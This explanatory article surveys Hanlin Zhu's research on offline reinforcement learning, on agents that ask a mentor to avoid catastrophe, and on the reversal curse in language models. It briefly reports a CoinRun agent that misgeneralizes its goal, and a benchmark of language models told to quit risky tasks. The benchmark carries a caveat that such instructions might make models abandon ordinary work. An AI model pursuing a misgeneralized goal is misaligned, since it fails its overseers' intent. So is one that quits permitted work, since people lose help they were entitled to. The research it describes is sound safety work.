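# Hanlin Zhu on avoiding catastrophe by asking for help and on the reversal curse

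## Hanlin Zhu's training and his early work on learning from recorded data, to 2023

Hanlin Zhu is a machine-learning theorist who proves theorems about what systems can learn from training, usually alongside small experiments. He studies how a system should act when it has little evidence or when mistakes would be serious, and how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, store facts and reason with them. He started in offline reinforcement learning, where a program has to learn good behaviour from existing records without trying anything out.

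Zhu was an undergraduate in the Yao Class, a selective computer science programme at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In autumn 2021 he began a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, under Jiantao Jiao, who works in electrical engineering and statistics, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence. The *Our People* page of Russell's research centre at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, lists Zhu's interests as machine-learning theory (especially for reinforcement learning), theoretical computer science and mechanism design, the study of rules for markets and votes. That entry seems out of date. On his own website, Zhu gives the reasoning of language models as his main interest and lists AI safety among his broader interests, along with decision-making and reinforcement learning. The site still describes him as a fifth-year candidate,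 but he has since finished his doctorate. *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026), a list from June of that year, includes his thesis, *Towards Understanding and Improving Large Language Model Reasoning*.

Searches for Hanlin Zhu also turn up namesakes. For instance, the bibliography dblp lists a 2025 paper on superconducting coils under his name, almost certainly by someone else.

### Policies, rewards and regret

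In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a program that steers a robot, makes a series of decisions. At each step, it observes its situation, or state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes this mathematically with a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each pair of state and action, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

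A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, somewhat below 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

Regret measures how much worse a learner does than some reference policy. Suppose an expert earns 0.9 in each of 100 rounds, while the learner earns 0.4 in the first ten rounds and 0.9 after that. The learner's regret is 5. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round goes to zero.

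### How a language model learns

Zhu's papers on how language models reason use a few different terms. They begin in 2024 with the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often cannot say who or what B is. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its basic training is next-token prediction, in which it must assign a probability to every token that could follow the ones so far. The model computes a score for each candidate, called a logit. To turn the logits into probabilities, it raises e to the power of each one and divides each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three candidates become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

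The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Here that is about 0.41 if the first candidate was right and 2.41 if the third was. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each of the model's internal numbers, called weights, it calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. This pushes the correct token's logit up and the others down, with the strongest downward push on the tokens that had the most probability.

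Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position take in information from earlier positions, with more coming from those whose vectors closely match its own. After the last layer, the model computes the logits from the vector at the last position.

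### Learning from records alone

Reinforcement learning became famous for programs that could lose millions of games while learning to play well. Hospitals and self-driving cars on public roads cannot learn through so many failures. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner instead gets a fixed set of records, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The policy that chose the recorded actions is called the behaviour policy. The learner has to find a better policy without testing it.

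Recorded data is uneven, which can mislead a learner. Suppose a clinic has treated 1,000 patients with drug A, of whom 60% recovered, and only four with drug B, whose true recovery rate is 50%. There is a 5 in 16 chance that three or more of the four B patients recovered, giving B a recorded rate of at least 75%. A learner that picks the drug with the higher recorded rate would then prescribe B, lowering every later patient's chance of recovery by ten percentage points. Larger problems make this worse, because a program that searches thousands of policies for the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high.

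The standard solution is pessimism, in which the learner uses a low estimate of each option's value, subtracting more when there are fewer records. If the deduction is 1/√n for n records, a simple formula with the right general shape, drug A drops from 0.60 to about 0.57 and drug B drops from 0.75 to 0.25, so the learner stays with A. It would do so even if B had a perfect four out of four, since B's estimate would then be 0.50.

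With two drugs, this only requires counting. In a realistic problem, hardly any state occurs twice, so a neural network has to estimate values for states that are not in the data, and there is no simple count n of the observations supporting each estimate. Two of Zhu's offline papers study how to be pessimistic in that setting and how much data it takes.

### The A-Crab algorithm

Zhu, Rashidinejad and Jiao (2023) propose an algorithm called A-Crab in *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Zhu led the work while a visiting researcher at Meta. Over many rounds, A-Crab sets an actor, which is the current candidate policy, against a critic, which is a function that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state.

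In each round, the critic picks the value estimate that rates the actor's choices lowest relative to the recorded ones, among estimates that roughly fit the data. An estimate fits when an action's value equals the reward it brought plus γ times the estimated value of the state it led to. The gap between the two sides is the Bellman error, and a parameter β sets how heavily this error counts against an estimate. The actor then shifts probability toward the actions that the critic scores higher. The final output is an even mixture of the policies from all the rounds.

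Most of this comes from an earlier algorithm, ATAC, which Ching-An Cheng and colleagues published in 2022. A-Crab changes how the critic measures fit. ATAC squares the Bellman errors, so random noise in the rewards adds up even when the estimate is right, and Cheng and colleagues had to subtract a correction for it. A-Crab averages the errors without squaring them, so noise in opposite directions cancels. Real errors could cancel too, with an overestimate in one state hiding an underestimate in another, so the critic has to keep the average small under many different weightings of the records at once. This is enough for the proof because the difference in value between two policies can be written in terms of average Bellman errors.

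With N records, A-Crab's shortfall against a policy that the data cover shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, the best possible rate, while ATAC's guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/N^(1/3). Halving the error therefore takes four times the data with A-Crab and eight times with ATAC. Zhu and colleagues also prove that the slower rate comes from ATAC itself, not just from Cheng's analysis of it. In their counterexample with a million records, about 10,000 records concern an action that gives a reward of 1 or 0 on a coin flip, and the rest concern an action that always gives 0.51. If the recorded coin flips come out well enough, ATAC chooses the coin and loses an average of 0.01 in reward per decision, where the optimal rate would allow a loss on the order of 0.001.

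However, the proof relies on an average about four standard deviations above the true one, which has roughly a 3-in-100,000 chance of occurring. That chance stays about the same as the dataset grows, which is enough for a result about rates, but it gives no reason to expect ATAC to fail in ordinary use.

### What the data must cover

No method can learn about a policy whose states and actions are missing from the data, so every theorem in this field has a coverage condition. The usual condition limits the largest ratio of how often the target policy would visit a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. Zhu and colleagues instead limit the root mean square of this ratio over the data.

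Their example shows how much the worst ratio and the averaged measure can differ. If the data contain a certain action once in 10,000 records and the target policy would take it once in 100 decisions, the worst ratio is 100, but the averaged measure is only about 1.4, because the policy rarely takes the action and poor knowledge of it does little harm. The worst ratio still appears in the theorem, but only in an extra term that shrinks as 1/N and soon becomes negligible.

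The theorem's other conditions are harder to check in practice. The critic's class of functions must contain a good approximation to the true value of every candidate policy, and the class of weightings must contain the right one for the target policy. The records must also be independent draws, whereas real logs are long runs of connected steps. In return, A-Crab does not need ATAC's demanding assumption that the critic's class be at least approximately closed under the Bellman update. The learned policy is also at least about as good as the behaviour policy if β grows more slowly than √N, given enough data and good enough function classes.

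Zhu and his coauthors ran A-Crab and ATAC eight times each per dataset on simulated walking and hopping robots from D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets. They report higher returns and less variation between runs for A-Crab in several settings, including a walker with randomly generated data and a hopper with a mixture of mediocre and expert data. These results support the theorem less strongly than they may seem to, because the version tested adds ATAC's squared error back in, a combination that worked better, and replaces the theorem's class of weightings with a crude one that is easier to compute. It also has one extra setting, which they chose for each dataset from eight values while keeping all the other settings as in ATAC. That choice would be hard to make with only recorded data.

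### The augmented-Lagrangian paper

Shortly before, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Conservative Offline RL with General Function Approximation via Augmented Lagrangian*, had reached the 1/√N rate by a different method. Paria Rashidinejad led this paper, and Russell was a co-author. Their algorithm, CORAL, searches directly for the weights that turn the frequencies in the data into the frequencies with which a good policy would visit each state and action. For a single decision, the resulting frequencies must sum to one, and over many steps they must match where the policy would take the agent. An optimizer that works from a finite sample can get a higher estimated reward by breaking these rules. In one two-action problem, the plain method loses a sixth of a point of reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a probability that does not fall with more data.

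Earlier researchers had added a penalty for straying from the behaviour policy. Rashidinejad and colleagues instead add the square of the inconsistency, a device from constrained optimization known as the augmented Lagrangian. They illustrate the difference with a small example from earlier work. An agent starts in state A. Going left leads to B and a reward of 1. Going right leads to C, where only one action gives a reward, and the data contain no visits to C. Half the records show the agent going right from A and a quarter show it going left. The plain method scores the two choices equally, even with unlimited data. The penalty for straying favours going right, the more common choice in the records. The squared penalty rules out going right, because that policy would spend time in C and no reweighting of the data can account for that time. The algorithm therefore avoids the unknown state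 without explicitly estimating uncertainty.

CORAL's guarantee is narrower than A-Crab's. It requires the data to cover the best possible policy, by the strict worst-ratio standard. A-Crab's guarantee holds relative to any policy the data cover, and it uses the averaged standard. The 2022 CORAL paper also has no experiments.

### The limits of pessimism

If drug B in the clinic example really cures 90% of patients, the most likely record is four recoveries out of four. The deduction lowers that to 0.50, against 0.57 for A, so the pessimist keeps prescribing A. If six more patients took B and nine of the ten recovered, the decision would switch to B. But pessimism only discounts what is already in the records, and an offline learner cannot treat six more patients. The theorems have the same limit, since they only guarantee a policy close to the best one the data cover, which may be poor.

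A worse case is when a deployed agent reaches a state unlike anything in the records. Every action there is unfamiliar and gets about the same low estimate, so a pessimistic agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as future work, following the offline phase with a limited number of live trials. This works only if some mistakes in those trials are tolerable. Where they are not, the agent has to get the missing information from someone who already knows what to do, and from 2024 Zhu worked on learners that can ask a mentor.

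## Avoiding catastrophe by asking a mentor for help, 2024 to 2026

Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at Berkeley, conceived and led the project behind Zhu's first paper on learners that can ask for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) look for conditions under which a learning agent can provably avoid catastrophes, meaning irreparable errors. These include robotic car crashes and serious medical mistakes, as well as the larger disasters that people fear from AI. They posted the paper in February 2024 and published it at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in July 2025. Plaut proved all the results, while Zhu helped brainstorm the proofs and constructed counterexamples to several early conjectures.

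### Payoffs as chances of survival

In each round, the agent observes a situation, given as a list of n numbers, and either acts or asks the mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows the action they would take, and the agent takes it. An action's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, provided none has happened yet. The agent's goal is to maximize the product of the payoffs, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run.

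Online learning, in which an agent has to do well while it is still learning, usually aims for sublinear regret on the sum of payoffs. That goal is too weak for avoiding catastrophe, because an agent that takes a 0.1% risk in every round has a nearly perfect average payoff but only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues therefore aim for subconstant regret, meaning that total regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. They also want the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to go to zero.

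The paper defines regret as the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of the agent's. Earlier versions subtracted the products themselves, which keeps regret small when the mentor is bad, even if the agent is much worse. If the mentor has a 1% chance of surviving and the agent has a 0.01% chance, the products differ by less than 0.01, but the logarithms differ by 4.6.

The agent never sees a payoff. This is realistic, since a driver finds out whether they crashed, not how likely a crash was. All the agent's information comes from the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to carry an answer over to new situations. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption local generalization. Write m(x) for the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) for the payoff of action a there. Then for some constant L and any two situations x and x′,

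|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The left side is the difference in safety, in situation x, between the action the mentor would take there and the action the mentor took in x′. The right side is L times the distance between the two situations. Suppose a doctor ignored a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, and the next patient has a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, ignoring the second spot is at most one percentage point less safe than what the doctor would have done.

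### Why a few questions are not enough

Even with this assumption, an agent that rarely asks for help can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove this with an example in which each situation is a random point between 0 and 1 and the agent has two possible actions. They divide the interval into equal sections. In each section, one action is always safe, and the other carries a small risk that is largest in the middle and falls to zero at both ends. Because both actions are safe at the boundaries, the safe action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization, so asking in one section gives no information about which action is safe in any other.

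With 1,000 sections, 1,000,000 rounds, 100 questions and L = 1, the steepest risk that local generalization allows peaks at 1 in 2,000 and averages 1 in 4,000. The agent never asks a question in at least 900 sections, which contain about 900,000 rounds. It can only guess there, so it picks the wrong action about 450,000 times. Its chance of surviving all of them is about e^-112, or less than 1 in 10^48, even though the mentor follows a policy that never takes any risk.

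With only 50 sections, the agent could ask once in each and know everything. With a million, each wrong guess would do so little harm that the agent would survive with a probability of about 88%. In the proof, the number of sections lies between the number of questions and the number of rounds, and all three grow. If the share of rounds with a question goes to zero, the worst-case chance of survival does too.

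This world is so hard because the mentor's policy flips back and forth without any pattern. Real mentors presumably follow more structured rules, so a positive result is still possible.

### Following a learner and checking for familiarity

The algorithm builds on Hedge, a standard method for online learning. Hedge keeps a weight for each candidate policy and picks one at random, favouring those with high weights. In randomly chosen rounds, the agent asks the mentor and lowers the weights of policies that would have acted differently.

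Before acting on Hedge's proposal, the agent searches its stored answers for the situation closest to the current one in which the mentor took the proposed action. If the distance between the two exceeds a threshold, the agent asks the mentor and stores the answer. For example, if Hedge proposes ignoring a 3.1 mm spot, the agent goes ahead without asking only if the mentor has ignored a spot of nearly the same size. If the mentor ordered a biopsy for a 3.05 mm spot, that answer does not count because the mentor took a different action.

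Hedge limits how often the agent departs from the mentor's choice, and the distance check limits the risk each departure adds to at most L times the threshold. With one dimension and L = 1 again, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the paper's settings give a threshold of 0.0001 for a run of 1,000,000 rounds. The agent asks in about 10% of rounds and departs about 100 times, so the total added risk is about 0.01. For a billion rounds, the threshold is 0.000001. The agent asks in about 3% of rounds and departs about 1,000 times, but the total added risk falls to 0.001. The total can go to zero because longer runs use a stricter threshold from the start, not because the risk shrinks as a given run goes on.

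The theorem assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn, and it uses two measures of simplicity, the VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of situations for which every way of assigning one of two actions to each situation matches some policy in the class. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best learner, when the opponent chooses each situation after seeing the learner's earlier answers and some policy in the class is correct every time.

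The difference is large even for simple rules such as "order a biopsy if the spot is wider than c", with one rule for each c. This class of rules has VC dimension 1, because no rule in it orders a biopsy for the smaller of two spots but not the larger. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because the opponent can always choose a size in the middle of the range where c might still lie.

Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the rate of asking both go to zero if the class of mentor policies has finite Littlestone dimension. Finite VC dimension is also enough if the situations are smooth, meaning that no group of situations is more than a fixed number of times as likely as it would be under uniform sampling. These are the same conditions that make ordinary online learning possible, so a mentor and local generalization are enough to make up for the danger of catastrophe and the lack of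 observed payoffs. The theorem doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because the class of mentor policies in that proof has a VC dimension equal to the number of sections, which grows without limit.

### From safety to reward

A safe agent can still do its job badly. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the guarantee to rewards in MDPs where the agent cannot return from some states. Zhu was not an author of the first version, *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (2025), but is an author of the final paper, which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2026.

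Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of the agent's two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. An agent that tries one may be stuck in Hell, and pessimism doesn't help because both actions are equally unfamiliar. Some earlier definitions of regret obscure this problem because they cover only the states the agent reaches. An agent in Hell then counts as a success, since nothing it does there matters. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor from the same state, let each act separately, and compare their total rewards.

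Their proof is a chain of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another:

1. They take a learner that expects to hear the right action after every round and tell it only in a random fraction of rounds. If the learner would have made at most 5 mistakes with full information, then asking in one round in 20 raises the limit to an expected 100.
2. They add the distance check, which caps the cost of each mistake. This gives a more general form of the ICML result, because it works with any suitable learner and not just Hedge.
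3. They show that an agent with the resulting safety guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, with no change to the algorithm.

The third step is surprising because avoiding catastrophe in a particular environment does not usually bring high reward. It works because the agent never observes payoffs, so its behaviour cannot depend on them. The safety guarantee must then hold for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including those chosen afterwards in the proof to measure whether the agent has strayed from where the mentor would have gone. If the total chance of straying is 3% and the reward per round is at most 1, straying loses the agent at most about 3% of the maximum reward. The rest of the regret comes from choosing worse actions in the states the agent reaches, which the proof bounds separately.

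The final result, Theorem 10, is that some algorithm has both sublinear regret and a sublinear number of questions, even with infinitely many states, under the earlier learning conditions and local generalization for the environment's transitions. Plaut and colleagues believe it is the first such guarantee for this kind of MDP. The smoothness condition is more restrictive than before because it now applies to the environment itself. A deterministic world with infinitely many reachable states does not satisfy it, so such a world requires a class with finite Littlestone dimension, which even the biopsy rules lack.

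### Earlier theory and Russell's assistance games

According to Plaut and colleagues, Vanessa Kosoy had shown in 2019 that an agent can outperform its mentor in the long run if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The newer theorem guarantees only that the agent matches its mentor, but Kosoy assumed finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses about the world. In 2020 Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter also combined a mentor with Bayesian inference, in which the agent updates probabilities over possible worlds. They focused on safety, and their reward guarantee measures the agent's performance from whatever situation its past errors have left it in. Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian inference because it is rarely practical to compute in complex environments, and rely on distances instead.

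The mentor papers also differ from Russell's better-known proposal, the assistance game, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to defer. Suppose a planned action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, while checking first with the person, who will veto the action if it is bad, is worth 6. The agent in the mentor papers does not estimate what anyone wants or make this calculation. Instead, its designers build in a rule to ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar. A machine in an assistance game may stop deferring because it has become confident in a wrong idea of the person's preferences, whereas an agent with the built-in rule stops asking when its distance measure makes a dangerous situation look familiar.

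### Can an agent tell what is unfamiliar?

The theorems assume that the agent can measure distances perfectly, in a description of the world where local generalization holds. Plaut and colleagues argue that if the danger from a spot jumps sharply just above 3 mm, a good description would place 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. They add that the agent needs only the distances, not the description itself or the value of L. This is a fair point, but it moves most of the difficulty into the distance measure. They accept that the requirement amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. They also prove that the guarantee fails without local generalization.

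The two papers are purely theoretical, and the slides for the ICML talk list applications to reinforcement learning and language models as future work. Plaut has tested related ideas with other coauthors, though not this algorithm. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right in training but could be anywhere in the test, so the trained agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. A second agent, trained on the test levels, served as the mentor.

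Asking for help always improved the results. But asking based on the agent's uncertainty worked worse than asking at random moments, and asking based on an anomaly detector worked only about as well as asking at random. The agent that asked based on uncertainty mostly did so at the wall, after it had already missed the coin. Trinh and colleagues found signs that the agent's internal features did not represent the coin at all. If so, two scenes that call for different actions can have nearly the same description, which local generalization rules out.

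Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments. No method came first in more than three environments, and random asking again did surprisingly well. Simple confidence scores clearly beat the anomaly detector in 10 of the 19. But random asking would not be enough where a single mistake can't be undone, because an agent that asks in a tenth of rounds faces nine out of ten dangerous moments without help. These results count against current detectors more than against the idea of asking, because in CoinRun a request policy trained directly on the test levels did far better than random asking.

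### The cost of covering the space

The number of questions in Theorem 10 grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) for T rounds and n dimensions. Ignoring constants, the agent asks about 32,000 questions over 1,000,000 rounds in one dimension and about 534,000 in ten. The share of rounds with a question falls to 1% only after 10^8 rounds in one dimension and 10^44 in ten. The regret bound has the same exponent, so in ten dimensions a loss of about half the maximum reward over a million rounds is within the bound. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, and at that size the theorem's bounds are too weak to be useful for any realistic length of run.

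Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" in high dimensions, because the agent may have to collect answers throughout the space. They suggest starting the agent with recorded data, the subject of Zhu's earlier work, so that the mentor's answers would not have to cover the whole space.

Knowing the policy class in advance is a standard assumption in this field, and Plaut and colleagues leave relaxing it to future work. The ICML algorithm can also require a lot of computation, because it updates a weight for every policy in a finite approximation of the class. With a VC dimension of 10 and an accuracy of 0.0001, the paper's upper bound on the size of that approximation is about 10^56 policies. Plaut and colleagues hope to borrow methods from ordinary online learning that avoid listing every policy, and they say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

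### When there is no safe mentor

Matching a mentor's performance is of little use if the mentor is reckless. The ICML theorem requires only that the mentor's chance of surviving a round never falls below some positive number, but Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe. They write that perhaps people should avoid applications without such a mentor.

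A safe mentor may also be unavailable, for instance because one person cannot supervise thousands of systems. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with the option to do nothing, which always gives zero reward. The agent already has a policy that works in familiar situations, but elsewhere its losses can be arbitrarily large. Liaw and Plaut give a cautious algorithm with sublinear regret when situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve this if every situation is far from the familiar ones, because a single trial could lose as much reward as the agent could gain in the whole run, and the agent gets no information when it abstains. The approach requires that doing nothing be safe, as it is for a surgical robot before the first cut but not for a car at speed.

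Language models can also be told to stop. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, gave 12 models 144 risky tasks with simulated tools such as bank accounts and door locks. Instructions to quit whenever the model could not rule out harm or lacked information raised safety by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Merely mentioning that quitting was possible raised safety by 0.17. The effect varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and its safety score more than doubled, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit and became slightly less safe. Another language model did the scoring. The benchmark uses requests that leave out important details, so the results do not show how often the same instructions would make a model abandon ordinary work.

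## Why language models fail to reverse facts: the 2024 analysis and later findings

Zhu's first paper on language models concerns a failure that Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) had described in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, on short sentences about invented celebrities. Some sentences put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Others put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When given the description and asked for the name, the model was right 96.7% of the time for the description-first facts and 0% of the time for the name-first ones. For the name-first facts, it assigned the correct name no more probability than a random one.

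The training data also included facts about other celebrities in both orders, but even this did not help the model learn that such sentences can be reversed. However, GPT-4 could easily infer "B is A" when "A is B" was in the prompt. The failure only affects facts that a model has to recall from training.

### One row at a time

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Zhu and Baihe Huang contributed equally, and Jiao and Russell were among the co-authors. The team studied training dynamics, or how a model's weights change during training, rather than what a model could represent in principle.

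They start with a bilinear model, which reads one token x and predicts the next token y. The logit, or score, of y is

l(y | x) = xᵀ Θ y,

where x and y are the tokens' vectors and Θ is a square matrix of trainable weights. In the simplest case the vectors are one-hot, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The formula then just picks out the entry of Θ in row x and column y.

Suppose the vocabulary is A, B, C and D, all weights start at zero, and the model takes one training step of size 1 on the sequence "A B". The weights become:

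| Token read | A next | B next | C next | D next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.25 | **+0.75** | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| B | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of B after A rises from 25% to about 48%, while the probability of A after B stays at 25%. More training steps on the same sequence can bring the first probability close to 100% without changing row B. Zhu and colleagues call this weight asymmetry. It comes from the usual cross-entropy loss, which on each example adjusts only the scores of what follows the token just read.

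Real token vectors are not one-hot, so an update for A can leak into the predictions for B. The leak is small if the vectors are nearly perpendicular. For two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.1, an update that raises the forward logit by 1 raises the reverse logit by only about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The paper's theorem for random vectors is

reversal loss / its starting value ≥ (training loss / its starting value)^ε,

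where ε can be as small as one likes if the vectors have enough dimensions. With ε = 0.01, the training loss can fall to a thousandth of its starting value while the reversal loss stays above 93% of its own. This holds even though the training data contain every other pair in both orders.

### The theorem for transformers

The paper's main result, Theorem 3, is about a simplified transformer with one layer. It learns three-token sentences such as "A → B" and "B ← A", in which the arrows stand for inverse relations such as "is the parent of" and "is the child of". The weights start at zero. If the training data contain "A → B" but not "B ← A", then with enough training

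P(B | A →) → 1, but P(A | B ←) ≤ 1/M,

where M is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With 800 tokens, the reversed fact never gets a probability above 0.125%, which is a blind guess.

The proof again relies on the rows of a matrix. In this transformer, the last token of the prompt, the arrow, does not attend to itself, so it attends only to the entity before it. The prediction therefore depends only on that entity's row. If B never comes first in a training sentence, its row stays at zero.

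The same reasoning applies to chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Suppose a model learns from separate sentences that Ann's mother is Beth and that Beth's mother is Cara. Zhu and colleagues prove that the model's probability for each fact can approach 1 while its probability for the direct answer to "Who is Ann's maternal grandmother?" stays at or below 1/M. Training has raised the weights from Ann to Beth and from Beth to Cara, but not the weight from Ann to Cara. If the model first writes "Beth", it can use the link from Beth to Cara. Earlier theory attributed the value of written steps to limits on what a transformer can compute, but this explanation would apply even to a model that could represent the direct answer.

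However, the simplification makes the theorem easier to prove than it should be. The prediction depends only on the entity, so the arrow has no effect. The model would give the same answer about Ann's mother and Ann's grandmother, and no amount of data could teach it that one arrow reverses the other. A real transformer does use the arrow, so experiments are needed to test whether it fails in the same way.

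### Experiments with deeper models

Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style model with a vocabulary of 800 tokens. The training data contained 140 pairs in both directions and 60 in only one, 340 sentences in total. Across ten random seeds, the model learned those sentences almost perfectly but predicted the 60 missing reversals no better than chance. As in the theory, the logits were asymmetric, large for every direction in the training data and close to zero for the missing ones.

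The failure disappeared when the fact was in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training separate models on sentences that state a fact and then its reversal. These models could complete the reversal for new combinations of names. That is weak evidence of reasoning, because the answer is always the first token of the prompt, so a model could copy it. Berglund's result with GPT-4 is more convincing.

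### How much depends on the assumptions?

Starting from zero weights is the least important assumption. It makes the untrained row exactly uniform, but the theorem for the bilinear model also allows small random weights, or a pretrained model that initially gives the new facts roughly uniform probabilities.

Assuming that names are single tokens is more restrictive, since most real names have several. Zhu and colleagues have no theorem for longer names, but they repeated the experiment with names of two and three tokens, including some names that shared tokens. They also tried models with 12 and 48 layers, vocabularies from 20 to 2,000 tokens, and different ways of encoding word order. The models failed to reverse facts in all these settings.

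The argument depends on embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) being nearly unrelated. Zhu and colleagues found that the embeddings in their trained models were nearly perpendicular, even with far fewer dimensions than tokens. But they had paired names at random, so the models had no basis for relating one name to another. In a variant of the grandmother test, the three names in each chain shared a token, as in A7, B7 and C7, and the model did infer the missing link for new chains.

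The transformer theorem also treats each entry of its matrix as a separate weight. In a real transformer, these entries come from multiplying smaller matrices that all the tokens share, so training on one fact can change the predictions for another. Two later papers show how much this can matter.

### When transformers do learn to reverse

The most direct challenge comes from *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025), which asks whether ordinary transformers inevitably fail to reverse facts. Wang and Sun gave each entity its own trainable vector, as in Zhu's single-token setting. They trained for three million steps on six pairs of inverse relations, with between 2,500 and 100,000 entities from which to learn the rule. This was far more data than Zhu used, since Zhu's largest vocabulary had room for only 350 pairs in both directions.

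Wang and Sun measured the mean reciprocal rank of the correct answer, which is 1 if it always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. On unseen reversals, their models scored between 0.81 and 0.975, and even those with one layer did well. These are the best scores from any point in training, so they somewhat overstate the models' performance, but they are far above chance. Theorem 3 still holds under its assumptions, but those assumptions exclude something that standard transformers can learn.

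One possible reason is that most of Wang and Sun's entities appear on both sides of some relation, so the model learns about each one both as a word to read and as a word to predict. That can't be sufficient, though. For *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained a small transformer on all but 200 of the 40,000 possible statements about 1,000 entities. Every entity appeared on both sides of many facts, yet the model got almost none of the missing reversals right. The difference may come from the length of training or from the random tokens that Coda-Forno and colleagues put around each statement, but neither paper settles this.

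Accuracy in Wang and Sun's experiments also fell to 0%, whatever the depth of the model, when they gave the entities two-token names, like a first name and a surname. They suggest two causes. One is that a transformer recognizes a name in its lower layers and prepares to write one in its upper layers, and it may not connect the two representations of the same person. The other is that names that share tokens activate some of the same internal units, so learning about one Smith disturbs what the model stores about another.

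To test this, Wang and Sun built a model that predicts the internal vector for the next entity instead of the next token. It learned many reversals, though the performance of deeper versions fell almost to zero when 20 entities shared each name token. Adding a memory layer that keeps the names apart helped a lot. But the designer has to know in advance where in the model each entity's vector forms, and the memory layer relies on every name referring to a different entity. The two changes are therefore more useful as evidence for the diagnosis than as practical fixes. If Wang and Sun are right, weight asymmetry is a symptom of poorly connected representations, at least for names longer than one token.

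### Zhu's follow-up: the identity bridge

Zhu is the third author of *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which revises the 2024 conclusion. The paper analyses a one-layer transformer whose matrix is the product of two trainable matrices. Gradient descent tends toward a matrix with a small nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), which favours simple, repetitive structure. The paper proves that the reversal curse still occurs if the data contain only forward facts. But it disappears if the data also contain statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which add no information about who is married to whom.

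A two-by-two matrix, with one row and one column each for A and B, shows why. If the data only require the entry from A to B to be 1, the nuclear norm is smallest when the entry from B to A is 0. If the data also require the entries from A to A and from B to B to be 1, the nuclear norm is about 2.24 when the entry from B to A is 0 and 2 when it is 1. The matrix with the smallest nuclear norm then contains the reversed fact, even though no training example stated it.

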